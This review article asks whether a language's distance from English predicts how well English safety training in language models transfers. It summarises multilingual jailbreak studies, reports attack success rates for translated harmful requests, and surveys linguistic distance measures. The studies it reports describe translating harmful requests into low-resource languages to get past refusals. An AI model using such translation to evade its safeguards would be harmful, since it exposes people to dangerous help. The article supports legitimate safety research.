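# Does a language's distance from English predict how well safety training transfers to it?

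## How safety training in English reaches other languages

Safety transfer is the degree to which safety behavior that a language model learned in one language carries over to another. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can converse in dozens of languages, but their developers do most of the safety training in English. A model may therefore refuse a request for a bomb design in English but fulfill it in Zulu. Researchers documented the problem in 2023 and have measured it many times since. They agree that it is worse in some languages than in others, but agree less about why. Part of the reason is surely that models learn from far less text in Zulu than in French. Zulu is also distant from English, with no known common ancestor and little shared grammar or vocabulary, and that distance may matter in its own right.

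### Pretraining, post-training and refusal

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, most of them from the web. The same network trains on English, Japanese and Icelandic pages together, in very unequal amounts, and gains some competence in each language.

A language's resource level is the amount of text in it available for this training. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, estimate it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use. They class a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive (Chinese, for example), medium-resource if it makes up between 0.1% and 1% (Korean), and low-resource if it makes up less (Swahili). Other researchers divide the levels differently.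 Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource, but Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, class it as mid-resource. They also class Hindi as high-resource, while Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, put it in the third of their four tiers.

Next, in post-training, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers and then align it with human preferences about safety (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025, *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*). The safety stage is meant to teach refusal, which means declining requests the model judges harmful, for example by answering a question about bomb-making with an apology.

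One common way to train refusal is direct preference optimization (DPO). The developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, marks one answer in each pair as preferred, and adjusts the model to make that answer more probable relative to the other. For example, a prompt might ask how to steal a car, with a refusal as the preferred answer and a set of instructions as the rejected one. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) assembled more than 4,000 such pairs in each of 12 European languages for *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. To their knowledge, this was the first published European dataset of its kind.

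The source language is the one in which developers train a behavior, and the target language is the one in which someone tests it. If a team trains a model on English examples and then tests it in Latvian, English is the source and Latvian is the target. Safety transfer is high if the model refuses harmful requests in Latvian nearly as often as in English.

Pretraining makes transfer between languages possible. A network that has read many languages represents similar meanings in partly similar ways, so a change made by training on English examples can also affect answers in Latvian. Part of the mechanism is a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. But the overlap between languages is incomplete. According to Deng and colleagues, a model learns many languages in pretraining, and later safety training does not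 properly regulate that ability. Yong, Menghini and Bach call this "mismatched generalization". GPT-4 could write coherent, harmful instructions in Zulu, but its safety training evidently did not extend to that language.

### The translation test

Nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of test. The researcher takes a list of harmful requests in English, translates each into the target language, sends it to the model and has the answer judged, either by people or by another language model. The result is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer:

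ASR = harmful answers ÷ harmful requests

A model that gives harmful answers to 26 requests out of 200 has an ASR of 13%. Lower is safer.

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that the model understood the requests and rejected them, or that it did not understand them. Yong, Menghini and Bach labeled each answer according to whether the model engaged with the request, rejected it, or produced something unclear. When they gave GPT-4 requests in Hmong, two thirds of its answers were unclear. Some were nonsense, and others only identified the language or translated the request into English. This is why Hmong's ASR of 29% is well below Zulu's 53%, even though GPT-4 rejected only 5% of the Hmong requests and 17% of the Zulu ones.

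Figures from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers score answers differently. Ifebi and colleagues translate each answer into English and count the attack as successful unless a classifier labels the answer a refusal. Atil and colleagues have GPT-4o sort the untranslated answers into safe, unsafe and invalid, and count only the unsafe ones as successes. Both groups tested the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Swahili versions of requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions. Ifebi and colleagues report an ASR of 96%, while Atil and colleagues report 36%. The difference in scoring is probably the main reason, although the two groups may also have used different translations. Comparisons between languages are most reliable within a single study, where at least the judge and the scoring rule stay the same.

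### The first findings

Yong, Menghini and Bach tested GPT-4 in twelve languages, using Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The attack success rate was just under 1% in English, 0.6% in Italian and 2.7% in Mandarin, but 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. Their best-known figure, 79%, is the success rate when an attacker tries each request in all four low-resource languages and needs only one of them to work. The same attack with four high-resource languages succeeded 11% of the time.

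Deng and colleagues began with a pilot on ChatGPT, using 15 requests in 30 languages, in which the average unsafe rate climbed from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. For the main study they had native speakers translate 315 requests into nine languages, which removes the worry that bad machine translation was doing the work. The rates came out much lower but the slope remained:

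| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Unsafe answers were about three times as frequent in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Two teams tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in Bengali with different requests and translators, and found similar rates of unsafe answers, 13.3% and 12.7%.

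ChatGPT's unsafe rates follow resource level well on average but rather poorly for individual languages. The rate was 7.9% in both Swahili, a low-resource language, and Vietnamese, a high-resource one, but 18.1% in Thai, a medium-resource language. Some other property of a language may therefore also matter.

The difference between high-resource and low-resource languages also depends on sending the request plainly. When Deng and colleagues put a well-known English jailbreak prompt (a text designed to get a model to bypass its safeguards) before each request, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers around 80% of the time in both groups of languages. Plain translated requests are better for studying transfer because a strong jailbreak can hide any difference the language makes.

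A third early paper, *All Languages Matter* (2023), compared four models across ten languages and reached a similar conclusion. It found some evidence that English safety training generalizes, but held that developers would still need to train safety directly in other languages.

### Where the evidence stands now

Three literature reviews have since covered the field. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that the gap between research on English and research on other languages is still growing.

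*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies in detail. The dominant finding was that models are safer in English. Most of the studies (86%) only measured existing models, so they can show that safety differs between languages but provide little evidence of how that safety arose. About 85% of the datasets reviewed include at least one language from the Indo-European family, to which English belongs. Fewer than 11% include a Turkic, Uralic or Dravidian language. The review also groups languages by resource level, using a six-class scale that runs from "Winners", with abundant text and strong industrial support, down to "Left-Behinds", with virtually no digital footprint. Nine datasets in ten include a Winner, and about one in thirteen includes a Left-Behind.

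The most recent review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), is also the most directly relevant to transfer. Lemofouet and colleagues selected 50 studies from roughly 1,500 and asked what limits the spread of safety training. Their main answer is pretraining coverage, since alignment helps mainly in languages that the model already knows well. Their second is linguistic structure. They write that models tend to split text into many small fragments when a language has rich word formation or an uncommon script, which weakens the model's grasp of meaning and so its refusals. That is plausible, but they cite several studies on coverage and none on structure. They do connect linguistic distance with one experiment, but it tested prompts that mix several languages, not requests in a single language.

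English is not always the safest language in newer tests. Atil and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to 6% of plain English requests and 1.5% of Bengali ones. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B did so for 13.5% of requests in English and 4% in Spanish, but 49.5% in Telugu.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, ran a broader test, using versions of 200 harmful requests in up to 60 languages. For two of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, the attack success rate (ASR) was at or below 0.5% both in English and on average across translations. Olmo-3.1-32B's ASR rose from 0% in English to 13.7% in translation, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 13% to 5.3%. The translated requests also changed some details, such as which drug or weapon was named, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language. GPT-OSS's low ASR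 came with refusals of nearly a third of the harmless look-alike requests, though human raters thought that only 65% of such requests were harmless.

Language models no longer always have a large safety gap between languages. When a model's attack success rate (ASR) is close to zero in every language, resource level and distance from English have almost no variation to explain. Whether distance predicts transfer still matters for models like Olmo and for the many smaller open models with a wide gap.

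### Two explanations for one pattern

The question is whether, among languages with equal amounts of training text, a model with English safety training has a higher attack success rate (ASR) in those farther from English.

A language can be far from English in several ways. It may belong to a different language family. It may have a large typological distance from English, a number that researchers compute from databases of the world's languages to measure how much two languages differ in structural features such as word order. Or it may have low lexical similarity to English, meaning that the two share few words or word forms, as is true of Korean but not of Dutch.

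The condition about equal amounts of text is needed because languages far from English tend to have less text. Most of the languages that dominate the web are European, and most of those are related to English. French, for example, is closer to English than Zulu is and has much more text. A chart of ASR against distance would therefore slope upward even if distance had no effect and only the scarcity of text weakened refusal. This makes data volume a confound, a third factor that can make distance look like a cause.

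Languages are more informative when their closeness to English doesn't match the amount of text they have. Icelandic is close to English but has little text. Both are Germanic languages with the same basic order of subject, verb and object, and everyday words such as *hús* and *bók* are recognizably "house" and "book". But fewer than half a million people speak Icelandic, and its share of the web is well below 0.1%. Japanese is one of the best-represented languages on the web, though it is far from English. It has no known relation to English, it puts the verb at the end of the sentence, and even its many English loanwords are written in a different script.

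If only data volume matters, a model should refuse harmful requests more reliably in Japanese than in Icelandic. If only distance from English matters, the reverse should be true. If both matter, the effect of distance should show up between languages with similar amounts of text. The model should then refuse more reliably in Icelandic than in Basque, which has about as little text and is unrelated to English, and more reliably in German than in Japanese.

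In the 2023 test of GPT-4, the attack success rate (ASR) was 43% in Scots Gaelic and 2.7% in Mandarin. Gaelic is Indo-European, like English, but has little training data, while Mandarin is unrelated to English and has plenty. Shared ancestry did not protect Gaelic. However, the comparison is a weak test of distance in general, because Gaelic puts the verb first and shares little everyday vocabulary with English.

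Languages with more pretraining data are also more likely to be included in safety training. A company with many Japanese customers has good reason to write safety examples in Japanese, and much less reason to write them in Icelandic. If a model still refuses harmful requests in Japanese, the cause may be the large amount of Japanese in its pretraining data, or the model may have had safety training in Japanese, so that nothing needed to transfer from English. Developers seldom publish enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

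Distance from English is the right measure only if the model's safety training was in English. *MPO* (2025), a paper on a method for multilingual safety training, treats English as the dominant language of Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, but both English and Chinese as the dominant languages of Qwen2.5. A model's dominant language is a reasonable guess at the language of its safety training, though the two may differ. If Qwen's developers also trained refusal in Chinese, Japanese is closer to the languages of safety training than its distance from English suggests, because it has borrowed a large part of its vocabulary and many of its characters from Chinese.

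Safety training may spread best to languages close to the one it was done in, whichever language that is. Alternatively, English may have a special position because it makes up so much of the pretraining text that a model handles other languages partly through it. Distance from English would then matter even for a model that learned to refuse in Chinese. Both hypotheses make the same predictions for a model with safety training only in English. Testing them separately requires changing the source language while holding the rest constant, as Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani did when they trained copies of one Llama model on refusals, using a different European language for each copy.

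## Measuring how far a language is from English

Linguists have no agreed way to measure the distance between two languages. A researcher can compare family trees, grammar, sounds, vocabulary or the activity inside a language model, and the results often differ. Hindi is related to English and Japanese is not, so a family tree puts Hindi closer. But Hindi and Japanese have nearly the same basic word order, so by word order they are about equally far from English.

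### Family trees

Glottolog, an online catalogue of the world's languages, places each language in a tree whose root is the common ancestor of its family. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) measures how closely two languages are related by the share of points that their paths from the root have in common. In a simplified tree, the path to English runs through Indo-European, Germanic and West Germanic. The path to Dutch shares all three points, the path to Hindi shares only Indo-European, and the path to Japanese shares none. English is therefore closest to Dutch, then to Hindi, and its relatedness to Japanese is zero.

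This measure needs no data on grammar or vocabulary, so it is available for nearly every language. It is also too coarse to rank Japanese, Zulu and Basque, which all have a relatedness of zero to English. Within a family, the score depends partly on how finely linguists have divided the branches. Blaschke and colleagues point out that large or well-documented families have deeper trees, which makes scores from different families hard to compare.

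### Structural features

The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) is a database in which linguists classify languages by features of grammar and sound. In the chapter *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, Matthew Dryer counts 564 languages whose usual order is subject–object–verb (SOV) and 488 whose order is subject–verb–object (SVO). English is SVO, as in "the dog chased the cat". Japanese is SOV, so the words in *John ga tegami o yonda* ("John read the letter") come in the order "John letter read".

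Grambank is a newer database with 195 grammatical features for about 2,500 languages. Its designers chose features that almost never logically imply one another, whereas many features in WALS do. For example, any language with subject-verb-object order must also put the subject before the verb.

The table below gives the WALS values of six word-order features for four languages. An adposition is a word such as "in" that comes before its noun (a preposition) or after it (a postposition). A genitive is a possessor, such as "the girl's" in "the girl's cat". An oblique is an additional phrase, such as "with a key" in "she opened the door with a key".

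| Feature | English | Dutch | Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, object and verb | SVO | SOV or SVO | SOV | SOV |
| Subject and verb | Subject first | Subject first | Subject first | Subject first |
| Adposition and noun | Preposition | Preposition | Postposition | Postposition |
| Genitive and noun | Both orders | Noun first | Genitive first | Genitive first |
| Adjective and noun | Adjective first | Adjective first | Adjective first | Adjective first |
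| Object, oblique and verb | Verb–object–oblique | No dominant order | No value | Oblique–object–verb |

The simplest distance is the share of features on which two languages differ, leaving out any feature with a missing value for either language. Blaschke and colleagues use this method and accept a pair of languages only if they can compare at least half of the features. In the table, English differs from Dutch on three of six features (0.50), from Hindi on three of five (0.60) and from Japanese on four of six (0.67). Hindi and Japanese agree on all five features recorded for both, so their distance is zero.

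A distance of 0.50 seems too large for two languages as closely related as English and Dutch. The method treats any two different labels as completely different. Dutch uses SVO in simple main clauses and SOV in subordinate clauses, so it partly agrees with English, but the method counts its label, "SOV or SVO", as completely different from "SVO". When the list of features is short, a single editorial decision can also change the distance a lot. CALS's *Features for English*, which contains a copy of the WALS data, puts the English genitive after the noun, as in Dutch, whereas Dryer's current WALS entry, *Order of Genitive and Noun*, gives neither order as dominant. Using the copy's value reduces the distance between English and Dutch from 0.50 to 0.33.

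### URIEL and URIEL+

Most AI researchers who need a distance take it from URIEL, a 2017 database that combines WALS with several others. URIEL represents each language as a set of vectors, which are lists of numbers:

- The syntactic vector has a 1 or a 0 for each of many yes-or-no questions about grammar, including word order.
- The phonological vector does the same for general properties of the sound system, such as tone.
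- The inventory vector records which vowels and consonants the language has.
- The family vector records which families and branches it belongs to.
- The geographic vector gives its distance from 299 points on the globe.

*URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) expands URIEL with five more sources, including Grambank. It raises the number of languages with syntactic data from 2,269 to 3,730 and adds a morphological vector, which covers how words change form.

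The geographic vector suits English poorly because it assigns a single location to a language spoken worldwide. In the original URIEL, the geographic distance between English and French is 0.00.

Before computing a distance, URIEL has to merge sources that may disagree. Under its "union" rule, an answer is 1 if any source gives a 1. The distance then depends on the angle between the two languages' vectors, *u* and *v*. The first step is their cosine similarity, S:

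S(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Two distances follow from it:

cosine distance = 1 − S(u, v)

angular distance = (2 ÷ π) × arccos S(u, v)

For vectors of ones and zeros, *u · v* is the number of questions answered yes for both languages, and ‖u‖ is the square root of the number of yes answers in *u*. Both distances run from 0, for vectors that point in the same direction, to 1, for vectors that share no yes answers.

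The first five features in the table can be turned into eight yes-or-no questions. Does the language use SVO? Does it use SOV? Does the subject come before the verb? Does it have prepositions, or postpositions? Can the genitive come before the noun, or after it? Does the adjective come before the noun? In that order, the vectors are:

- English: 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1
- Dutch: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1
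- Hindi and Japanese: 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1

English and Dutch each have six yeses and share five, so S = 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. English and Hindi share three, and Hindi has five in total, so S = 3 ÷ √(6 × 5), or 0.55. The same four languages now have these distances:

| Pair | Share of features that differ | Cosine distance | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Dutch | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| English–Hindi | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
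| English–Japanese | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Hindi–Japanese | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Dutch is now clearly closer to English than Hindi is, because a vector can record that Dutch uses both SVO and SOV. Hindi and Japanese are equally far from English, and they differed in the first column only because Hindi has no value for the sixth feature.

Cosine and angular distance always rank pairs of languages in the same order, but they space them differently. By cosine distance, Dutch is 37% as far from English as Hindi is, and by angular distance it is 59% as far. A study that compares only ranks would get the same result with either measure, but one that fits a straight line might get different results.

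For years it was unclear which formula URIEL used to calculate distances, because its documentation describes angular distance and the documentation for lang2vec, the tool most researchers use to query it, describes cosine distance. *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (Toossi, Huai and colleagues, 2024) recalculated the published distances for all 16 million language pairs. Angular distance on union vectors reproduced 93% of the syntactic distances, while cosine distance reproduced 24%. Khan and colleagues made angular distance the default in URIEL+.

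### Shared words and letters

URIEL's typological vectors don't include vocabulary, so researchers often compare vocabulary using the Automated Similarity Judgment Program (ASJP), a collection of short lists of basic words, such as "water" and "hand", in thousands of languages. The lists use a simplified phonetic spelling, so a language's script doesn't affect the comparison. The linguist Gerhard Jäger has calculated a dissimilarity score for each pair of lists that accounts for which sounds tend to correspond across languages. Blaschke and colleagues subtract his score from 1 to get a lexical similarity.

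A cruder method is to count how many strings two collections of text have in common. The usual formula is the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = items in both A and B ÷ items in A or B

The items can be words, single characters, sequences of three characters (trigrams) or subword tokens, the fragments a model splits text into before processing it. English *water* contains the trigrams *wat*, *ate* and *ter*. Dutch *water* has the same three, so the similarity is 1. German *Wasser* contains *was*, *ass*, *sse* and *ser*, so the similarity is 0, although the English and German words have the same ancestor. Jäger's method can rate such a pair as similar because *t* in English often corresponds to *s* in German.

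String overlap also depends on script. Hindi and Urdu are almost the same language in everyday speech, but Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Urdu a form of the Arabic one, so ordinary texts in the two languages share hardly any characters. Blaschke and colleagues therefore ran one version of their experiments after converting every text to Latin letters. URIEL and URIEL+, by contrast, hold no information about scripts. That omission probably matters for language models, since script affects which tokens two languages share.

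### Distances from inside a model

Some researchers measure distance by how similarly a model processes two languages. For *mPLM-Sim*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave 11 multilingual models the same 500 sentences in many languages. At each layer, they averaged each sentence's activations into one vector. To compare two languages, they took the cosine similarity between each sentence's vectors in those languages and averaged it over all 500 sentences.

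To see what this similarity reflects, Lin and colleagues compared it with other measures across 32 languages. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rise and fall together exactly, and a correlation of 0 that they have no linear relation. The averages over the 11 models were:

| Other measure | Correlation with mPLM-Sim |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.65 |
| Syntax | 0.55 |
| Geography | 0.52 |
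| Family | 0.51 |
| Sound inventory | 0.29 |
| Phonology | 0.13 |

These figures are somewhat inflated because Lin and colleagues used the layer with the highest correlation for each language. In the model they examined most closely, the correlation with vocabulary peaked in the first layer and then declined, so one model can give different distances between the same two languages depending on the layer.

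A newer method, Attention Transport Distance, uses a translation model. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages*, had the model translate English sentences into dozens of languages. As it produces each word of a translation, the model puts more weight on some of the English words than on others. Averaging these weights over a whole translation gives a distribution over the words of the English sentence. Two target languages are close if their distributions are similar. Zhao and colleagues measure the difference between distributions P and Q as the least costly way to turn one into the other:

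W₂(P, Q) = √( min Σ γ(t, t′) × (t − t′)² )

Here γ(t, t′) is the amount of weight moved from position *t* in the English sentence to position *t′*, and the minimum is over all ways of turning P into Q. The final distance is the average of W₂ over all sentences and layers.

Many of the results are sensible. Urdu is closer to Hindi (1.27) than to Persian (1.49), though it shares a script with Persian. Finnish is closer to its unrelated neighbors Lithuanian and Latvian than to its relative Hungarian, perhaps because neighboring languages borrow words from each other. Word order has a less consistent effect. Vietnamese, an SVO language, is on average closer to other SVO languages (1.41) than to the rest (1.73). But Japanese, which is SOV, is no closer to other SOV languages (1.87) than to the rest (1.77).

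Attention Transport Distance is a poor choice for separating the effect of distance from the effect of data volume. Tamil and Amharic are far from almost every other language, and the translation model translates both poorly. When Zhao and colleagues added more languages with low translation quality, distances involving those languages tended to be inflated. A large distance can therefore mean that the model has learned little of a language, regardless of the language's structure. The published matrix also gives no distances from English, the source language of every translation.

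The activations behind mPLM-Sim also come from pretraining, so they may have the same problem. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.008) between the amount of pretraining data in a language and how well its mPLM-Sim scores matched its family relationships. The match was better for languages with many related languages in the model (0.62). The near-zero correlation is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show that a language's similarity to English is independent of how much text in that language the model was trained on.

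### Missing values

Linguists have described most languages only in part. Even after Khan and colleagues combined their new sources with URIEL, 87% of the values were missing. The original URIEL listed a distance between every pair of its 4,005 languages, although Toossi and colleagues found that it had no syntactic data for 43% of them and no data at all on grammar or sounds for 31%.

Toossi and colleagues worked out how URIEL handled missing values. If some of a language's values were missing, URIEL replaced them with 0, as if the language lacked those features. If all the values in a vector were missing, it replaced them with 1.

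Both rules can produce strange results. Suppose the example above had a ninth question, on whether the usual order is oblique–object–verb. Japanese has a 1, and Hindi gets a 0 because its value is missing. That missing value alone raises the angular distance between the two languages from 0 to 0.27. A language with no data at all would get a 1 for each of the original eight questions, which would make it identical to any other language with no data and put it at 0.33 from English, closer than Dutch at 0.37.

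Any one gap has less effect in a longer vector, but errors can still be large. URIEL lists a syntactic distance of 0.71 between Croatian and Serbian, which many linguists regard as varieties of one language, and only 0.46 between English and French. Khan and colleagues suspect that poor data is the cause. In URIEL+ the Croatian–Serbian distance is 0. Blaschke and colleagues found that lang2vec wrongly returns the maximum distance for some languages, whatever they are compared with, so they calculated their own distances from the underlying features.

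Instead of using default values, URIEL also offers vectors with gaps filled by *k* nearest neighbors, which predicts a missing value from languages that are similar in family, location and known features. If there is no record of where Faroese puts its genitives, for instance, the prediction might come from Icelandic and Danish. It will often be right, but it makes Faroese look structurally more like its relatives than anyone has observed. If structural distance then predicts refusal, this may partly be an effect of language family. Ponti and colleagues found that this bias toward related languages made URIEL's predicted WALS values form visible clusters. Toossi and colleagues, who cite that work, could not reproduce the filled-in vectors because URIEL's creators never published the full procedure.

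URIEL+ leaves a distance blank if two languages have no recorded features in common, unless the user chooses one of three methods for filling gaps. Khan and colleagues tested the methods by hiding a fifth of the known values and predicting them. The best method, SoftImpute, was right 89% of the time, compared with 80% for a baseline that used averages. SoftImpute uses broad patterns in the whole table of languages and features, without looking up a language's relatives. Its predictions can still reflect language family, because related languages produce many of those patterns. The test used values that linguists had recorded, so accuracy may be lower for languages with few records.

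Those are mostly low-resource languages, so their distances from English are the least reliable. Refusal also tends to be weakest in these languages. An error that grows as data becomes scarcer could hide a real effect of distance or create a false one.

### Correlated features, composites and varieties

Languages that put the object before the verb tend to have postpositions and to put the genitive before the noun. Hindi and Japanese do all three. The worked example treats each of these as a separate point of agreement, so it counts a single tendency three times. Grambank avoids features that logically imply one another, but its features can still be correlated.

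The linguists Harald Hammarström and Loretta O'Connor devised a distance that allows for such dependencies. Khan and colleagues compared it with URIEL and URIEL+ on 20 pairs of indigenous languages of Central and South America, and neither database agreed closely with it. The rank correlation was −0.05 for URIEL and 0.19 for URIEL+, and the difference between the two was too small to be statistically significant with so few pairs.

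Another problem with composite distances is that what they measure depends on their mix of features. URIEL+'s overall typological distance uses 607 features of grammar and 193 of sound, so despite its name it mainly measures grammar. A language with English-like grammar and unfamiliar sounds could also have the same overall distance as one with familiar sounds and very different grammar, though the two cases are probably not equivalent for a model that reads text. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, URIEL's composite had a correlation of only 0.36 with mPLM-Sim, compared with 0.55 for syntax alone, because it included features of sound that had little relation to the models' activations.

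A single vector per language also hides variation within that language. According to the entry *Omission of genitive suffix* in eWAVE, an atlas of English varieties, speakers on the island of Tristan da Cunha sometimes drop the *'s* in phrases like "the girl's cat", but speakers of White South African English do not. Such differences are small in English but larger in Arabic, whose spoken varieties differ considerably from the written standard. A model's training text may also be in a different variety from the one linguists described.

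### When two measures disagree

WALS classes Hindi as Indo-European, like English, and Japanese as part of a different family. Hindi and Japanese are therefore as far apart as possible on a family tree, but the distance between them in the word-order example is zero.

Suppose that a model with English safety training was trained on equal amounts of text in Dutch, Hindi and Japanese, and that its attack success rate (ASR) is 5% in Dutch, 10% in Hindi and 30% in Japanese. Family distance would fit this pattern well, since the ASR is higher in languages less related to English. Word-order distance would not explain why Hindi and Japanese differ. If the ASR were 30% in both Hindi and Japanese, word order would fit better. A researcher who tested only one measure could therefore conclude either that distance matters or that it doesn't, depending on the measure chosen.

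Other pairs of measures are so strongly correlated that their effects are hard to separate. Blaschke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between family relatedness and the lexical similarity they took from ASJP. When two predictors are that similar, adding or removing a few languages from a statistical model can change which one appears to matter. Separating their effects requires languages on which the two measures disagree, such as relatives of English that have replaced much of their inherited vocabulary.

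Two studies could also disagree about the effect of "syntactic distance" because they used different databases. Grambank and URIEL's syntactic features both describe grammar, but the correlation between them in the same analysis was 0.61, so each accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the other.

Having several measures to choose from also makes chance findings more likely. If a researcher tried six independent measures and none had any real effect, at least one would still pass the usual 5% significance test about a quarter of the time. The true figure is lower because real measures overlap. But a correlation with one measure is more convincing if the researcher chose that measure in advance or reported the results for all the others.

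## What distance predicts on ordinary language tasks

Before researchers studied refusal, they had long studied how abilities transfer between languages on tasks such as grammatical analysis, translation and reading comprehension. Their results matter for safety transfer because a model has to understand a request before it can judge it harmful. If distance from English did not predict comprehension among languages with similar amounts of data, there would be little reason to expect it to predict refusal.

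Some of these studies train a model on a task in English and compare how well it does in other languages. Others try many source languages for each target language, which can show whether closeness matters between any two languages or whether English is a special case.

### Early studies

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, built LangRank, a program that predicts which source languages will most help a given target language. They scored each predicted ranking from 0 to 100, with higher scores for placing the sources that helped most near the top. For dependency parsing (working out how the words in a sentence depend on one another), ranking by syntactic distance scored 23, by family distance 32 and by shared words 52. LangRank combined these measures with several others and scored 65. For part-of-speech tagging (labeling words as nouns,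 verbs and so on), syntactic distance scored 4 and LangRank 29.

Closely related languages were not always the best sources. For translating Bengali into English, the most helpful additional languages were Hungarian, Turkish and Vietnamese, while Hindi, a relative and neighbor of Bengali, ranked 27th. Hungarian and Turkish also helped many other languages, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the large datasets for these two languages may be the reason. Dataset size varied between languages, so it was a confound here as well.

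In *From Zero to Hero*, Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on five tasks only in English and tested them in other languages. In parsing, mBERT's score was 14 points lower in Swedish than in English and 60 points lower in Japanese, much as distance would suggest. The pattern was different for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. mBERT's score was about 14 points lower than in English for both Russian and Chinese, but 21 points lower for Hindi and 23 for Urdu, although Hindi and Urdu are related to English and Chinese is not.

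Across languages, tagging and parsing scores closely followed syntactic similarity to English, while inference and question answering scores closely followed the amount of pretraining text in the target language. Lauscher and colleagues think a model needs more text to learn what sentences mean than how they are built. Judging whether a request is harmful depends on meaning, so if they are right, refusal should transfer more like inference than parsing.

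The evidence for that contrast is thin, since each task had only 11 to 14 target languages. One result also suggests that some of the measures were proxies for other factors. For XLM-R, similarity of sound systems was the best predictor on four of the five tasks, even though the model processes only text. The study also found that a little training in the target language could make up for much of the loss. As few as ten sentences raised parsing scores by up to 40 points in some languages.

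### Distance and data in current models

mBERT and XLM-R are far weaker than today's models, so the old correlations might no longer hold. In March 2026, Guo and Sasano, in *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?*, repeated the analysis with six open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used 37 languages and three tasks:

- Belebele tests reading comprehension with four-option questions.
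- MMLU-ProX tests knowledge and reasoning with ten-option questions. It was available in only 19 of the 37 languages.
- In round-trip translation, the model translates an English sentence into the target language and back, and a program compares the result with the original.

For each model and task, the study correlated the score in each language with the language's syntactic distance from English, taken from URIEL+, and with the logarithm of its page count in Common Crawl. The table gives the range of these correlations over the six models. A negative correlation with distance means that models tend to score lower in languages farther from English.

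| Task | Syntactic distance | Common Crawl share | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | −0.41 to −0.60 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| MMLU-ProX | −0.59 to −0.78 | 0.50 to 0.82 | 0.65 to 0.87 |
| Round-trip translation | −0.60 to −0.72 | 0.20 to 0.51 | 0.70 to 0.74 |

Syntactic distance was a clear predictor for every model, and the other distances were much weaker. Correlations with phonological distance ran from −0.39 to 0.12, so the strong phonological effect in the 2020 study did not reappear. The earlier contrast between structure and meaning did not reappear either, because syntactic distance correlated more strongly with scores on MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge and reasoning, than with scores on Belebele.

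The combined index adds syntactic closeness and resource level, with a weight α that sets how much each counts:

index = α × 10 × (1 − syntactic distance) + (1 − α) × log₁₀(pages)

Guo and Sasano tried every weight α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest correlation for each model and task. Because they chose α on the same data they used to evaluate the index, the index's correlations are somewhat too high. The index also cannot do worse than syntactic distance or page count alone, because α = 1 gives the first and α = 0 gives the second. That it did at least as well as both in every case is therefore not evidence that they complement each other. The size of the improvement is more informative. In round-trip translation, the index did not improve on distance for Gemma-3-12B, where both had a correlation of 0.72. For Qwen3-8B on the same task, the correlation was 0.61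 for distance (ignoring the sign), 0.47 for page count and 0.73 for the index.

These figures also make it possible to estimate what distance adds once resource level is known. If *r* is the correlation for page count and *R* the correlation for the index, distance accounts for this share of the variation that page count leaves unexplained:

share = (R² − r²) ÷ (1 − r²)

For Qwen3-8B in round-trip translation, the share is (0.53 − 0.22) ÷ (1 − 0.22), or 40%. Across all 18 combinations of model and task, it ranges from about 19% to 53%. A meaningless measure would average about 3% with 37 languages and 6% with 19, so tuning alone probably doesn't explain these results. Among these languages, syntactic distance seems to predict ordinary performance beyond what web share predicts. Korean, for example, has syntax far from that of English, and Qwen3-8B translated it worse than its page count would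 suggest.

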